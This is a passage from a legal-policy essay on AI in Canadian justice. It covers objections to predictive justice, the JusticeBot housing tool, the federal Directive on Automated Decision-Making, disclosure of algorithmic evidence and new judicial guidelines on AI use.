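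Part of this objection is about poor forecasting, since a perfectly accurate tool would predict that judges will follow the Supreme Court. A language model can also give one appeal ruling more weight than 500 earlier judgments, so "counting" describes it less well. The rest of the objection holds however accurate the tool is, because a practice does not become lawful by being common.

### A forecast before the hearing

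Garapon and Lassègue write that predictive software gives the parties the solution, or a very precise idea of it, before the case begins. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre think this is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence, which allows a court to find someone guilty only at the end of a fair trial. They also cite Ricoeur's view that a trial moves a conflict from violence into language. The parties need to speak and be answered by another human being, and a result calculated outside the trial does not give them that exchange.

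Whether a forecast threatens the presumption of innocence depends largely on who sees it. Defence lawyers tell clients their chances before every trial, and this poses no threat. But a forecast of guilt can do so if the judge sees it before the first witness speaks, because the more accurate the judge believes it to be, the harder it becomes to listen to the defence with an open mind.

If testimony can change the result of a case, software that makes its forecast before the hearing will sometimes be wrong. Its forecasts could be perfect only if testimony never changed the result, and then the hearing would already be an empty ceremony. Ricoeur's point about being heard holds however accurate the forecast is, because even someone who is certain to lose has an interest in a judge who listens and replies. Fluent written reasons do not remove this objection, but a draft that the judge opens only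 after the hearing would avoid most of it.

### Would judges follow the herd?

Benyekhlef and Lefebvre fear that a judge sitting alone would find it hard to depart from a forecast that many colleagues would decide the case a certain way. Garapon and Lassègue call this the "effet moutonnier", or herd effect. Christin adds that a number always seems more reliable and scientific than a feeling about an offender, and that algorithms help create the situation they describe. Benyekhlef and Zhu had already written of an "eclipse of judgment" that encroaches on people's freedom to deliberate. In *Déléguer l'autorité au système*, Eltis (2024) also worries about judicial independence and case law that stops developing.

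When judges follow a forecast, their decisions enter the next set of training data, and the next forecast is more confident and more often right. High accuracy would then partly measure how often judges follow the forecasts. A perfect tool would make this worse, because a judge would have even less reason to depart from its forecast.

The evidence on whether judges would behave like this is mixed. Christin also found American judges who quietly set the statistics aside and relied on their experience, which she calls "foot-dragging". But those judges were resisting risk scores, which don't indicate what their colleagues would do, so the peer pressure that Benyekhlef and Lefebvre describe applies to outcome forecasts.

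Licoppe and Dumoulin (2019) come closer in *Judges, Algorithms, and Jurisprudence*, an interview study of a French pilot of predictive software. The software tested and rearranged existing tensions between judges' autonomy and outside control. Licoppe and Dumoulin point out that judges already work with templates, reference scales and standard categories. So the herd effect is not new, and some of it is desirable, since the law expects judges to treat like cases alike. Interviews cannot show how many judgments would have been different without the software.

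Benyekhlef and Lefebvre also cite Sigrid van Wingerden and Mojca Plesničar (2022), who warn that AI could let people inflict punishment without feeling responsible for it. They find it contradictory for a judge to hold the accused responsible for a crime while refusing responsibility for the sentence. A human judge has a reason for restraint that a machine lacks, because the judge could also suffer punishment. This objection, too, applies even when the AI's recommendation is correct, because a judge can still use it to avoid responsibility.

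Written reasons could make judges either more or less likely to accept a wrong forecast. A judge can spot a mistake more easily in a draft than in a bare percentage, but signing a well-written draft takes less effort than writing a judgment. Researchers could test this by giving judges the same file with a percentage, a draft judgment or no forecast, and planting errors in some of the forecasts.

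### Pressure to plead guilty

Forecasts can change criminal justice even if no judge sees them. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre argue that if an accused person uses one to decide whether to go to trial, a search for justice becomes a calculation of the odds. In Garapon and Lassègue's phrase, the prediction turns into an injunction. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre expect more plea bargaining, which is already common in Canada and which the Supreme Court protected further in *R. v. Anthony-Cook* (2016). Cases would move from the public courtroom to private talks between lawyers, and people would lose what the two authors call the experience of justice.

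Suppose a prosecutor offers six months in jail for a guilty plea, and a conviction at trial would bring 18 months. If the forecast chance of conviction is 70%, the average sentence from going to trial is 12.6 months, and even an innocent person may take the offer. If the chance is 25%, the average is 4.5 months and the trial looks better. A forecast can therefore encourage a trial as well as a plea, and the pressure to plead guilty comes mainly from the gap between the two sentences. But a prosecutor with the same forecast could lower the offer to four months, which would make a plea tempting again even when the case is weak.

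Even an accurate forecast would give an innocent person a strong reason to plead guilty if it predicted a conviction. Explaining the forecast would make little difference, although the reasons could show a defence lawyer which part of the case to strengthen. Unequal access seems the more practical danger, if prosecutors can afford good forecasts and legal aid lawyers cannot.

### The inconsistency of human judges

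Benyekhlef and Lefebvre answer the objection that human judges are inconsistent by quoting a senior American judge whom Christin interviewed. The judge said that the same case can end differently in two courts, or before the same judge two weeks later, and added, "Is that justice? I think it is." Benyekhlef and Lefebvre agree that justice needs something that nobody can calculate in advance, and argue that uncertainty makes a judge careful and moderate and leaves room for the facts of the case. In their view, a machine does not avoid human error, because it compiles and multiplies the fallibility of all the earlier judges.

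The last point is partly right. If most judges share a prejudice, software trained on their decisions will repeat it. But if one judge is harsh and another lenient for no good reason, averaging their decisions evens out the difference. The defence of uncertainty is even weaker. Judges need freedom to respond to differences between cases, but uncertainty doesn't help someone who gets a longer sentence for the same conduct because of the hearing date. Under Canadian sentencing law, similar offenders should receive similar sentences in similar circumstances. It would be reasonable to show judges how colleagues decided comparable cases, and why, as long as nobody presents the average as the right answer.

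### JusticeBot, a tool that does not predict

In *L'émergence et l'évolution des tribunaux virtuels au Canada*, Vermeys and Acevedo Lanas distinguish between replacing a mediator or judge with an algorithm and giving better information to the people in a dispute. The laboratory took the second approach with JusticeBot, which it launched for housing disputes in July 2021. *JusticeBot* (Westermann and Benyekhlef, 2023) uses the example of a landlord whose tenant often pays late to explain how the tool works.

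1. The landlord reads that the site gives legal information and not legal advice. She selects "landlord" and then the problem, that her tenant does not pay the rent.
2. JusticeBot asks whether the tenant is late at the moment. She answers no.
3. It asks whether the tenant is "frequently" late. The Civil Code does not define the word, so the page shows short summaries of past cases. One judge found that seven late payments in 12 months were frequent, and another that two in three months were not. She compares these with her own situation and answers yes.
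4. It asks whether the lateness has caused her serious prejudice. A landlord who could not pay her mortgage because of it might answer yes, and she does.
5. She learns that she may have the right to end the lease, and sees how similar cases ended. Some judges terminated the lease, while others ordered the tenant to pay on the first of each month.
6. The last page lists what she can do next: speak to a lawyer, try to settle or file a claim. She can also go back and change an answer.

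Legal experts built these paths by reading decisions and recording which questions judges ask. In bedbug cases, for instance, judges consider whether the landlord acted quickly and whether the tenant cooperated, although the legislation mentions neither. A deep-learning search helped the experts find relevant decisions, but fixed rules that a lawyer can check determine what information users see based on their answers.

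JusticeBot never predicts the outcome of the user's case or tells the user what to do. Westermann and Benyekhlef say this is because new cases are hard to predict, and cite the 2019 study. Instead, the user guesses how a judge would apply each test. Alexis still lists JusticeBot among predictive justice tools, next to COMPAS, and some users will surely read the list of past outcomes as a forecast.

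JusticeBot's design avoids several of the dangers above. It shows past cases one by one, with the facts that mattered to the judge, and it informs the parties rather than the court. But it relies heavily on users' own judgment, and the designers admit that a wrong guess can lead to inaccurate information. Landlords and tenants may also judge "serious prejudice" very differently, and both could come away encouraged. JusticeBot shows up to five cases in which a judge found that a test applied and up to five in which a judge did not. These examples help users understand the test, but they don't show how often landlords win, since users could see five of each whether landlords usually win or usually lose.

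The designers also hope that users will bargain on the basis of past outcomes, which is close to what Benyekhlef and Lefebvre fear in criminal cases. Treating the two kinds of case differently is defensible, because a landlord and tenant can settle a private dispute as they like, while a criminal conviction is a public act of the state. It is harder to defend when a tenant who could have won agrees to leave her home.

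By 5 May 2023, people had used JusticeBot more than 20,000 times, and almost 90% of them came from the housing tribunal's website. In the last 60 days of that period, 65% of users were tenants. 52% of tenants and 52% of landlords chose "Other" as their problem, which means that either JusticeBot did not cover their question or they could not find it. Westermann and Benyekhlef say these people lost only about 30 seconds on average, and that thousands of them described their problem, which helps the team decide what to add.

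Of the 35 users who answered the survey, 63% said they got the information they needed to understand their situation, 66% said they understood their possible next steps, and 89% said they would recommend JusticeBot. This sample is too small and self-selected to represent 20,000 uses, and the survey had no question about whether users settled a dispute or won a case.

Language models might help with the "Other" problem. Westermann and Benyekhlef suggested using them to match a user's own description to the right path, with humans still controlling the legal content. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Perspective of Prof. Karim Benyekhlef* (2024) reports that his team also compared JusticeBot with a generative model similar to ChatGPT, which invented articles of the Civil Code. That test is at least two years old and a poor guide to current models. The laboratory still lists JusticeBot among its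 tools in the programme of its 2026 summer school, and a new comparison on real tenants' questions would be more informative.

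## What must people be told when a machine helps decide their case?

JusticeBot leaves the decision to a human tribunal, but some public bodies use computers to make decisions or help make them. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre wrote in 2022 that this already seemed common in public administration, and that it happened to some degree in immigration and refugee cases. Researchers could not measure how common it was, partly because there was no public inventory of these systems.

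Procedural fairness entitles people affected by such decisions to know the case against them, to answer it before an impartial decision-maker, and often to receive reasons. Software can weaken these rights even when an official signs the decision. Suppose a program sorts visa applications into "routine" and "complex", and an officer refuses a complex one. If the refusal letter doesn't mention the sorting, the applicant cannot respond to whatever led the program to label her file complex. Lang (2021) argues that machine learning makes decisions harder to explain, so some people may not receive the reasons that administrative law owes them.

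The Michigan case that Benyekhlef cites as a warning shows how much a bad notice can matter. The 93% error rate that Millan reports comes from a review of about 22,000 fraud findings that the program, MiDAS, made automatically, so it may not apply to all of the more than 40,000 accusations. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), claimants alleged that the agency sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, did not explain why it suspected them, and treated a failure to reply within ten days as fraud. A federal appeals court let their due process claim go ahead.

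One alleged fault was that MiDAS spread a claimant's earnings evenly over a quarter, which made it look as if she had worked during weeks when she claimed benefits. A claimant who knew this could have answered with her payslips, without needing to see any code.

### What Canadian courts and tribunals use

Canadian courts and tribunals report more modest uses. The Action Committee's *Repository of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Initiatives in Canadian Courts and Tribunals*, an official list current to 27 February 2026, includes no tool that decides cases.

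The service that supports 12 federal tribunals has expanded a successful pilot of an AI legal research tool for its lawyers, and had nearly finished testing AI translation. It cannot impose AI on the tribunals, and each decides for itself whether to use it. The Courts Administration Service, which supports the federal courts, uses AI to translate judgments, and a specialist in legal language reviews each translation. In British Columbia, a program reads responses to civil claims and files them automatically if its confidence score for the text is high enough. Otherwise it flags the doubtful parts for a person to check.

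British Columbia's online Civil Resolution Tribunal has refused to use AI in its legal work. In demonstrations that its representatives attended, generative AI gave wrong answers even when it had only correct information to draw on. The tribunal concluded that checking everything would take more time than the tool saved. It also saw a risk to its reputation, because it had penalised parties for careless use of the same technology.

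The Superior Court of Québec began a pilot in autumn 2025 that gives volunteer judges chatbots for research, drafting and translation. The chatbots draw on a fixed set of legal sources and refuse requests to make a decision or write a judicial text.

### The federal Directive

The main federal rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which first took effect in 2019. Its definition of an automated decision system includes software based on simple rules or statistics as well as machine learning. The Directive applies when a department uses such a system to make an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. It does not cover systems still in testing.

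Before launch, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels, and the level determines most of the other duties.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely impact | Little or none | Moderate, short-term | High, hard to reverse | Very high, irreversible |
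| Notice before the decision | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published details of the system | Notice and published details of the system |
| Final decision | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Outside review | None | One expert, or a peer-reviewed article | One expert, or a peer-reviewed article | Two experts, or a peer-reviewed article |
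| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

People are also entitled to an explanation after the decision. For the lowest-impact systems, the department only has to publish a general explanation of common results. For higher-impact systems, it must give the client a plain-language explanation with any decision that denies a benefit or service. At every impact level, the department must test the data and the model for unintended bias before launch and monitor the outcomes afterwards.

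These are the duties under the 2023 amendments. According to GCcollab's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a page on a federal government wiki, consultations on a further revision ran until 8 January 2025, with publication planned for late spring. Anyone relying on a particular clause should check the latest text.

### Whom the Directive binds

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that AI systems involved in administrative decisions "are required to comply" with the Directive. The Directive makes a senior official, usually an assistant deputy minister, responsible for each system, and the Treasury Board can impose consequences under the Financial Administration Act. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre's claim that the Directive is not mandatory is therefore misleading. They cite an OECD report that attributed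 poor compliance to the Directive not being mandatory.

But the Directive is an internal government rule, not a statute. If a department gives no notice, the Directive itself gives the applicant no appeal or compensation. It only requires the department to tell her about whatever recourse she already has. In that sense the two authors' complaint is fair, because the government is mainly accountable to itself.

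The Directive also leaves out many public bodies. It does not bind provinces or cities, so it does not cover their police forces, which use most of the policing tools that Benyekhlef and Lefebvre describe. It also exempts agents of Parliament, including the Privacy Commissioner. The 2021 version excluded national security systems, but the 2023 text does not contain that clause.

Benyekhlef and Lefebvre cite a critical study by Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, to show that the Directive does not cover fraud detection. If so, the rules might not have covered a Canadian version of MiDAS. The words "related assessment" in the 2023 text may have narrowed this gap, since a fraud flag is an assessment that an official could use to stop someone's benefits.

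Prisons are another unclear case. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre doubted that the Directive covered them, because a prisoner is hardly a "client" receiving a service. The 2023 text still refers to clients, but it defines an administrative decision as one that an official makes under statutory powers and that affects a person's rights or interests. A prisoner's security rating seems to fit that definition. The legal scholar Céline Castets-Renard, whom Benyekhlef and Lefebvre quote, points out that criminal proceedings fall outside it. She argues that if the Directive did apply to policing, the government would have to treat police decisions as having a very high impact.

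Benyekhlef and Lefebvre also repeat the Citizen Lab's criticism that the impact assessment is a superficial checklist. This matters because the department answers the questions about its own system, and if it underestimates the impact, it owes people less notice and may let the software decide alone. Publishing the answers lets outsiders object, but only if someone reads them. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre report proposals for an existing body, such as the Privacy Commissioner's office, to supervise police use of AI. Independent checks would help with decisions about benefits and visas too.

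More broadly, they object to the principles behind Canadian AI policy, which come largely from the OECD and the G7 and often put economic growth alongside human rights. They argue that in a criminal case, a company's intellectual property must never compete with the right to a full defence.

### Why secrecy makes errors hard to prove

The due process argument in the 2022 report draws on *Les algorithmes et l'État de droit* (2021), by Simon du Perron and Benyekhlef, and starts from the burden of proof that defeated Ewert's discrimination claim. A person needs information about the tool to prove such a claim, but the public body or the vendor holds that information. If the vendor claims a trade secret, the person needs a court order to get the evidence, and may need some of that evidence to persuade the court to make the order.

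In *Aithaqi c. R.* (2020), a Quebec criminal case, a forensic laboratory had used STRmix, software that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. The laboratory was reluctant to release its complete internal study of whether the software worked, because it wanted to protect its intellectual property. To get it, the accused had to ask the judge for an order and show that the study was likely to be relevant.

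Benyekhlef and Lefebvre concede that this is not a heavy burden, but they find it a strange one to place on someone facing a new and complex technology. A defence lawyer who doesn't know where a program might fail will naturally ask for everything. The judge may then refuse the request as a fishing expedition, which the Supreme Court ruled out in *R. v. Gubbins* (2018).

The two authors also blame the trade agreement between Canada, the United States and Mexico, which restricts governments from demanding source code before they let software into the market. This obstacle is smaller than it looks because the agreement's digital trade chapter does not apply to government procurement. A police force or ministry can therefore make access to the code a condition of purchase. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat already requires federal departments to keep the right to test proprietary systems,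 and to let outside parties review them when an audit or court case requires it. However, that right belongs to the government, and the person affected still has to persuade the department or a judge to use it.

The Supreme Court dealt with a simpler form of secrecy in *May v. Ferndale Institution* (2005). The Correctional Service had moved five prisoners serving life sentences from minimum to medium security, although they had not misbehaved. It relied partly on the computerised Security Reclassification Scale. The prisoners knew which factors the scale used but not how many points each was worth, and the Service did not give them the scoring table when they asked.

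The Court held that the prisoners could not respond meaningfully to the rating without knowing how the Correctional Service had reached it. By withholding the table, the Correctional Service had breached its statutory duty to give prisoners the information behind a decision, or a summary of it, so the transfers were unlawful. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre cite the case in a footnote to identify the scale, but it also supports their argument. The case is a limited precedent because the duty came from the prison statute and the Court refused to extend the much wider disclosure rules of criminal trials to prison transfers.

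### Source code, test results or a plain account?

Benyekhlef and Lefebvre want the law to guarantee access to the source code and an understandable explanation of how the tool works. They also want the parties to be able to debate its design, since choices about data and weights are partly political. The Law Commission of Ontario also asked that everyone involved in a case be given a clear account of these choices.

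For most people, a plain account would be the most useful. It should include the facts the program used about them, the factors that counted most, and what the official did with the result. The prisoners in *May* needed the points table and their own scores. With these, a prisoner could notice that the scale had counted an old incident twice, or argue that a finished programme should have lowered his total.

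A plain account would not reveal discrimination, because a formula can look reasonable and still work badly for one group. Test results are better evidence of discrimination, especially error rates for each group in the place where officials use the tool. The two authors go too far when they make protection from discrimination depend on access to the code. In *Ewert*, the missing evidence was research on whether the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners, which the code would not have provided.

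Source code matters most when someone suspects that a program does not do what its makers claim. An expert could examine it under a confidentiality order, which would protect the vendor without shutting out the defence. The code of a machine-learning program may reveal little on its own, because much of the program's behaviour comes from its training data. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre recognise this when they list the technology itself as an obstacle, along with trade secrecy and lawyers' lack of training.

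A record of how an official used a language model may be the most useful evidence. If an official asks a chatbot to summarise a refugee claim and the summary leaves out a threat, the claimant needs to see that summary. The instructions given to the chatbot and the version of the model would help an expert find out whether the same omission happened in other files.

### Quebec's notice law and the laboratory's submissions

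Bill 64, which Quebec adopted in September 2021, requires a public body to tell people when it uses their personal information to make a decision based exclusively on automated processing. It must tell them no later than the time of the decision, and give more information on request. A separate rule requires notice of profiling technology. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre called these protections a first for Canada, but did not know how they would apply to the police.

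The word "exclusively" leaves a large gap. If an employee approves every result with one click, the public body can argue that a person made the decision, so it owes no notice. The federal Directive is better on this point because it covers decisions that software makes "in whole or in part". But Quebec's rule has the force of a statute and applies to provincial and municipal bodies.

The Cyberjustice Laboratory took part in the debate over privacy reform. It lists a 2020 response by Pierre-Luc Déziel, Benyekhlef and E. Gaumond to a consultation on AI by Quebec's privacy regulator, as well as blog posts on Bill 64. Benyekhlef also spoke to the federal justice department about its strategic planning in October 2020. There is no evidence that any of this shaped Quebec's final law. Both federal privacy bills of the period died, Bill C-11 in 2021 and Bill C-27, which included a proposed AI act,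 in January 2025.

### What judges may do with AI

Judges in Canada have been writing their own rules for using AI. The first edition of the Canadian Judicial Council's *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024) opens with a preamble against delegating judicial decisions. Quebec's four main courts published joint guidelines on generative AI on 4 September 2026. According to L'Écho de Laval's *Les juges en chef émettent des directives strictes aux juges* (2026), the immediate cause was a *La Presse* report that March about a judgment that cited non-existent cases, which raised the possibility that a judge had used AI to write it.

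*Juger est un acte exclusivement humain* (Vernier, 2026) reports that the Quebec guidelines twice call judging an exclusively human act. The guidelines do not encourage judges to adopt AI, and they note that the courts had not yet approved any secure generative tool of their own, although the Superior Court's pilot was already under way.

The Canadian Judicial Council replaced its 2024 guidelines on 20 October. The new edition classifies uses of AI as permitted, limited or prohibited, according to *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* (Vernier, 2026). Judges must independently verify the results of any limited use. The guidelines apply to federally appointed judges. These include the judges of Quebec's Superior Court and Court of Appeal, who therefore have two sets of guidelines to follow.

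| Use of AI | Quebec's four courts | Canadian Judicial Council |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the wording of a judge's own text | Acceptable, except for draft judgments | Permitted |
| Summarise documents | Acceptable if strictly descriptive | Permitted if the judge checks the summary |
| Translate draft reasons | Not acceptable | Limited |
| Look for inconsistencies in the evidence | Advised against, as analysis of evidence | Limited |
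| Find the usual range of sentences or damages | Not acceptable if it helps determine the outcome | Limited |
| Assess credibility or decide the case | Not acceptable | Prohibited |

The Council also forbids judges from putting court documents into tools the court does not control. Its new edition covers newer risks, such as autonomous AI agents and documents with hidden instructions that can manipulate the AI reading them.

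Both texts state that a human must decide, as Benyekhlef and Lefebvre do. Most people who write about courts share that view, and none of the published accounts credits the laboratory. The closest match is a Quebec rule against asking AI for outside information that could affect the decision when the parties have had no chance to respond to it. That chance to respond is the open debate Benyekhlef and Lefebvre want, although the rule covers the information a judge receives, not the tool's design.

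The Council takes a different position on disclosure. Courts must be open about the AI systems they deploy, but individual judges generally do not have to disclose that they used AI. A federal official using a Level II system therefore has to give notice, while a judge who asks a program for the usual range of damages does not.

There are grounds for treating judges differently, because they do not reveal their law clerks' memos and they give written reasons that a higher court can review. These arguments are convincing when a judge uses AI to check spelling or prepare a chronology, but less so when it produces a range of sentences or damages. Anyone can check whether a cited case exists, but a reader cannot tell from the range alone that it leaves out the most relevant judgments. If the judge disclosed the range and the search behind it before ruling, the lawyers could point out any missing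 judgments.
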